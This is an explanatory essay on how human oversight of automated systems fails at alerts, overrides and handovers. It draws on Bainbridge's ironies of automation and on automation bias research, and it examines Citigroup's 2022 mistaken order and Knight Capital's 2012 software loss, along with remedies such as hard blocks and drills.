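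It is less clear who should receive the results. Publishing a live measure of market stress might lead every agent to sell in response to the same reading, just as a routing app can send most drivers to the same road. A regulator could instead use the information to set limits, or ask particular firms to change thresholds that are too close together. If dealers paused at 4, 6 and 8 per cent, some buyers would remain in the market at each stage, but the dealer with the widest threshold would bear more of the risk and might want something in return.

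## How shared control fails at alerts, overrides and handovers

An overseer may have a full view of the problem and the power to stop it, and still fail. She has to notice a warning and understand it, she or the software has to act, and the correction has to work. If these steps succeed with probabilities *w*, *u*, *a* and *r*, each given that the earlier ones did, the chance of stopping the harm is

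$$P = w \times u \times a \times r$$

At 90 per cent each, *P* is only about 66 per cent. Making one step perfect raises it to just 73 per cent.

### Five moments of failure

Sometimes no warning reaches anyone. In 2021 technicians at Citigroup's London trading firm switched off a check that duplicated another one. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the control that looked for repeated orders. In May an algorithm sent more than a million orders for the same share, at about 600 a second. The firm's risk staff noticed nothing, because the disabled control was supposed to alert them. An outside exchange spotted the fault. This account comes from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. More often a warning arrives, but among hundreds of others.

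A person may also see the warning and misread what the software is doing. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happened at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but no instrument directly showed how much was left. The operators inferred the amount from a tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started.

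When responsibility is unclear, the person and the software may both act, or neither may act. Suppose the garden company's software forecasts a sunny weekend and raises the compost order from 12,000 bags to 18,000. The buyer doesn't notice the change and adds 6,000 bags for the same weekend, so the shops receive 24,000. The next time, she assumes the software has adjusted the order for the weather, but it hasn't, and the shops run out.

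A correction can make matters worse if the person making it sees only part of the problem. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell that number at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase, so they split it in two and bought 2 million shares before the closing auction ended. They found the rejected sale afterwards. The purchase had pushed up the share price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. According to the PRA, the monitoring screen did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size.

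Finally, software may return control to someone who is out of practice. She is slower to understand the problem and more likely to correct it badly, which lowers *u* and *r*.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why a lack of practice is so hard to avoid. Writing about industrial plants, she observed that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. When operators have to take over, they need more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong, but the software has been doing the routine work that would have kept them in practice.

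An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments. After months of only watching, she may overshoot and have to correct herself, as a novice does. She then cannot easily tell whether the readings are swinging because of the original fault or her own corrections.

A person who takes over from software also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. Someone who takes over without notice has to make decisions before she has it.

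Having people watch the software is not enough, because experiments on vigilance suggest that even a motivated person can effectively watch a mostly unchanging display for only about half an hour. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Software can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks slowly, a controller can keep the pressure normal by opening a valve wider, until the valve is fully open.

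Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance from the World Road Association (PIARC), similarly advises designers to avoid automating so much that the user becomes bored.

Later studies support her concern more for some skills than for others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

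*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) found a decline in Polish doctors' skill at spotting growths unaided after four centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent after it. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop.

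### Automation bias

Even a well-practised person may rely on software too much. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured this bias by asking students to monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When it failed to report a problem that the gauges showed, those students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid.

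Experience reduces the bias but does not remove it. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, the most experienced radiologists were right about 82 per cent of the time when the system's suggestion was correct and 45 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

Relying on software is often sensible, which makes the habit hard to break. If 199 of every 200 warnings are harmless, a trader who dismisses them all is right 99.5 per cent of the time and saves many hours. Her experience gives her almost no reason to read the next warning, even though missing a single one could cost more money than all the saved time was worth.

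### Citigroup's mistaken order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order system had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of index units, each worth more than $7,600. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

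The trader then looked at a field that normally showed the basket's value. Its price feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a.m. a window opened with 711 warnings, showing 18 at a time. The PRA found that 65 came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest from soft blocks, which a trader can. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list, and it showed no figure because the price data was missing. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down.

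The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final window then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK". The trading system rejected another seven orders and began selling the remaining $189 billion of shares in small portions over the day.

Two teams might have caught the mistake. At 8:48 the desk that usually monitored such orders had handed over to another desk because staff were on leave. Within six seconds of the sale reaching the trading system, the covering desk received 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million. Its screen showed that they all came from one trader. Share prices were falling and clients were asking why, so the staff rang other desks and searched the news, but they did not connect the fall to the alerts. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts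 about suspended orders. This team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31 and followed up four hours later.

Meanwhile, automatic controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders, worth $163 billion. At 9:07 the trader checked whether a colleague had booked the client's trade, saw an unexpected and growing position in European shares, and found the error. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the sale at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount. It lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4 per cent from its previous close.

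The FCA concluded that a hard block on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the sale before it reached the market. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by May 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The London desk added the same limit 11 days after the mistake. A hard block on orders above 95 per cent of a share's average daily trading volume would also have stopped the sale. London already had one for orders sent straight to an exchange, but not for orders sent through the algorithm.

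The $4 billion limit would still let through a mistaken sale of $3.9 billion, nearly three times what Citigroup sold that morning. The bank also needs a lower limit that a trader can exceed only with a second person's agreement. It had a soft block at $100 million, but the trader could override it alone. According to the PRA, internal auditors had warned in 2020 that managers in a related business were not monitoring such overrides, including those made in the same order system.

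Another control, which suspended sales of a share once its price had moved 15 per cent, was weaker than it should have been. The threshold had been 5 per cent until March 2020, when staff raised it to cope with volatile markets during the pandemic. Nobody reviewed the threshold in the next two years. At 5 per cent, the control would have suspended more of the orders, though only after the share prices had moved.

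### Knight Capital's faulty repair

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost far more money through a mistake in its software. In July 2012 it updated the program that sent its orders to exchanges, so that customers could join a new trading scheme on 1 August. A technician missed one of the program's eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

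The eighth server still had code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. The signal started the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

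At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them.

Once trading began, the faulty server kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and lost more than $460 million.

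Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up when the market opened, in an account with a $2 million limit. But the firm had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders. The account also held positions from several sources, so the staff could not quickly tell which program was responsible. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

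The technology staff reasonably suspected that the new code was the cause and removed it from the seven servers that had it. But Power Peg was still on those servers, and incoming orders still carried the signal that activated it, so the seven working servers began to fail in the same way. If Knight divided the orders evenly among its servers, the repair raised the share reaching the faulty code from one-eighth to all. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the program kept trading while the staff looked for the cause.

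The SEC found that a second technician could have noticed the missed server and averted the losses. Monitoring the e-mails could also have prevented them. These measures would have caught this particular fault, but an automatic limit on Knight's positions could have stopped the trading whatever the cause. The unwanted positions grew by nearly $150 million a minute on average, fast enough to reach the account's $2 million limit in about a second.

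Knight also needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting it would have had a downside, since the program handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. But the staff could have done it without knowing what was wrong, and the repair would then have done no further damage.

### Blame and the moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and blaming them protects the technological system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The trader who typed in the wrong field and the technician who missed a server are easy to blame in this way.

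Newspapers mainly blamed the operators for the Three Mile Island accident. The operators had made serious mistakes, but Elish points out that the control room gave them misleading information and that managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter that started the accident. Her article also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber.

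The description fits the employee at the covering desk better than the Citigroup trader, who could have cancelled the basket when the warnings appeared and later approved a sale that the final window correctly valued at about $196 billion. The employee had taken over the monitoring only eight minutes before the order. The 284 alerts that the employee missed came from a type of order that the desk did not normally watch, while clients were asking about the falling market. The FCA found that the usual monitoring desk had also had a vacancy for a year.

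The FCA and the PRA fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million. Holding the firms responsible avoids putting the blame on one employee, but it leaves open whether any person was really in control.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two tests for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, partly in response to the debate about autonomous weapons. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or operation to understand what it can do and to recognise that others can rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

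Neither test requires a person to approve each action. A traffic signal that never gives two crossing streams a green light at the same time can pass the tracking test without anyone watching, because it responds to the engineers' reason for having signals. It passes the tracing test if an engineer understands the rule and accepts responsibility for it.

Citigroup's order system failed the tracking test. The bank wanted to sell $58 million of shares without disrupting the market, but the software acted on a number entered in the wrong field. Some controls responded to the bank's reasons, since they blocked or suspended most of the basket. A hard block on the basket's total value would have brought the system much closer to passing, because the bank never had a reason to sell $444 billion of shares.

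The result for tracing is less clear. The trader did not know that the value field had lost its price feed, and the covering staff did not understand their alerts. Managers had been warned repeatedly about weak controls, and their colleagues in New York already had the missing block. The managers may have understood enough to be responsible for leaving the gap, but the regulators' findings do not identify one person who knew how the parts fitted together. If nobody did, the system also failed the tracing test.

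Knight failed the tracking test. One part of its software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, which was the reason to stop trading, but this information never reached the part that was sending orders. Knight also appears to have failed the tracing test. Nobody on duty seems to have known that Power Peg could still run, or they would not have removed the new code. The chief executive had signed a certificate about the firm's controls in March 2012, but signing it did not give him the understanding that the tracing test requires.

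The two tests are more useful before an accident than after one, because they do not determine how much blame each person deserves. A manager can use them beforehand to ask which facts should make the software stop and who understands it well enough to be responsible for it. If she cannot name anyone, adding another person to watch a screen will probably not help.

### Evidence for five remedies

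The evidence is strongest for hard blocks. On the day of Citigroup's mistake, they removed more than half of the basket, while the trader overrode all the other warnings. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of an almost unavoidable block on prescribing two drugs that interact dangerously. Clinicians dropped the order in 57 per cent of cases with the block and 13.5 per cent without it, but the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients. A hard block therefore suits an action that is almost never right, such as selling $444 billion of shares, and needs a quick way to request an exception where delay is dangerous.

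The evidence for showing fewer alerts is weaker than one might expect. Nobody can read 711 warnings properly, but the Citigroup trader also clicked past a single window that showed the correct total. Perhaps the trader had already stopped reading because the list was so long. Filtering is also risky, as shown by the team that never saw 226 of its alerts. Combining related alerts would be safer than deleting them. The covering desk could have received one message reporting that a single trader had just sent 284 orders worth $189 billion.

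Drills help people keep skills they rarely use, but may prepare them mainly for the events they rehearse. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, found that pilots handled emergencies well when these were presented as in training, but responded less consistently when the same emergencies surprised them. For situations where people must react fast, Bainbridge recommended frequent practice on realistic simulators. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she also recommended training in general strategies. At Knight, one such strategy would have been to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards.

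The evidence for naming one decision-maker comes only from individual cases. At Citigroup, there was a "general understanding" that the covering desk would take over, but its staff did not act on the alerts, and the second team e-mailed the desk only after the trader had cancelled the sale. Naming a person on each shift with the authority to cancel orders would have made it clearer who had to act. But without a usable alert, and a deputy for when they were busy or away, that person would have been a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

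Rehearsing the restart has the least direct evidence, though restarts can clearly go wrong. Citigroup's monitoring staff had the authority to release suspended orders, so an employee who mistook the suspensions for false alarms could have put up to $163 billion of sales back into the market. In October 2011, ten months before its major loss, Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend. A trading desk kept using the test data on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist but did not consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

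Herrmann proposes making the end of each intervention clearly visible, which might have helped at Knight, but he has not tested his designs. The reopening of US markets in March 2020, which followed years of industry tests, is more encouraging, though nobody can compare it with an unrehearsed one. A sensible rehearsal for a trading program would include finding the original order and having a second person confirm its size before anyone releases the rest.
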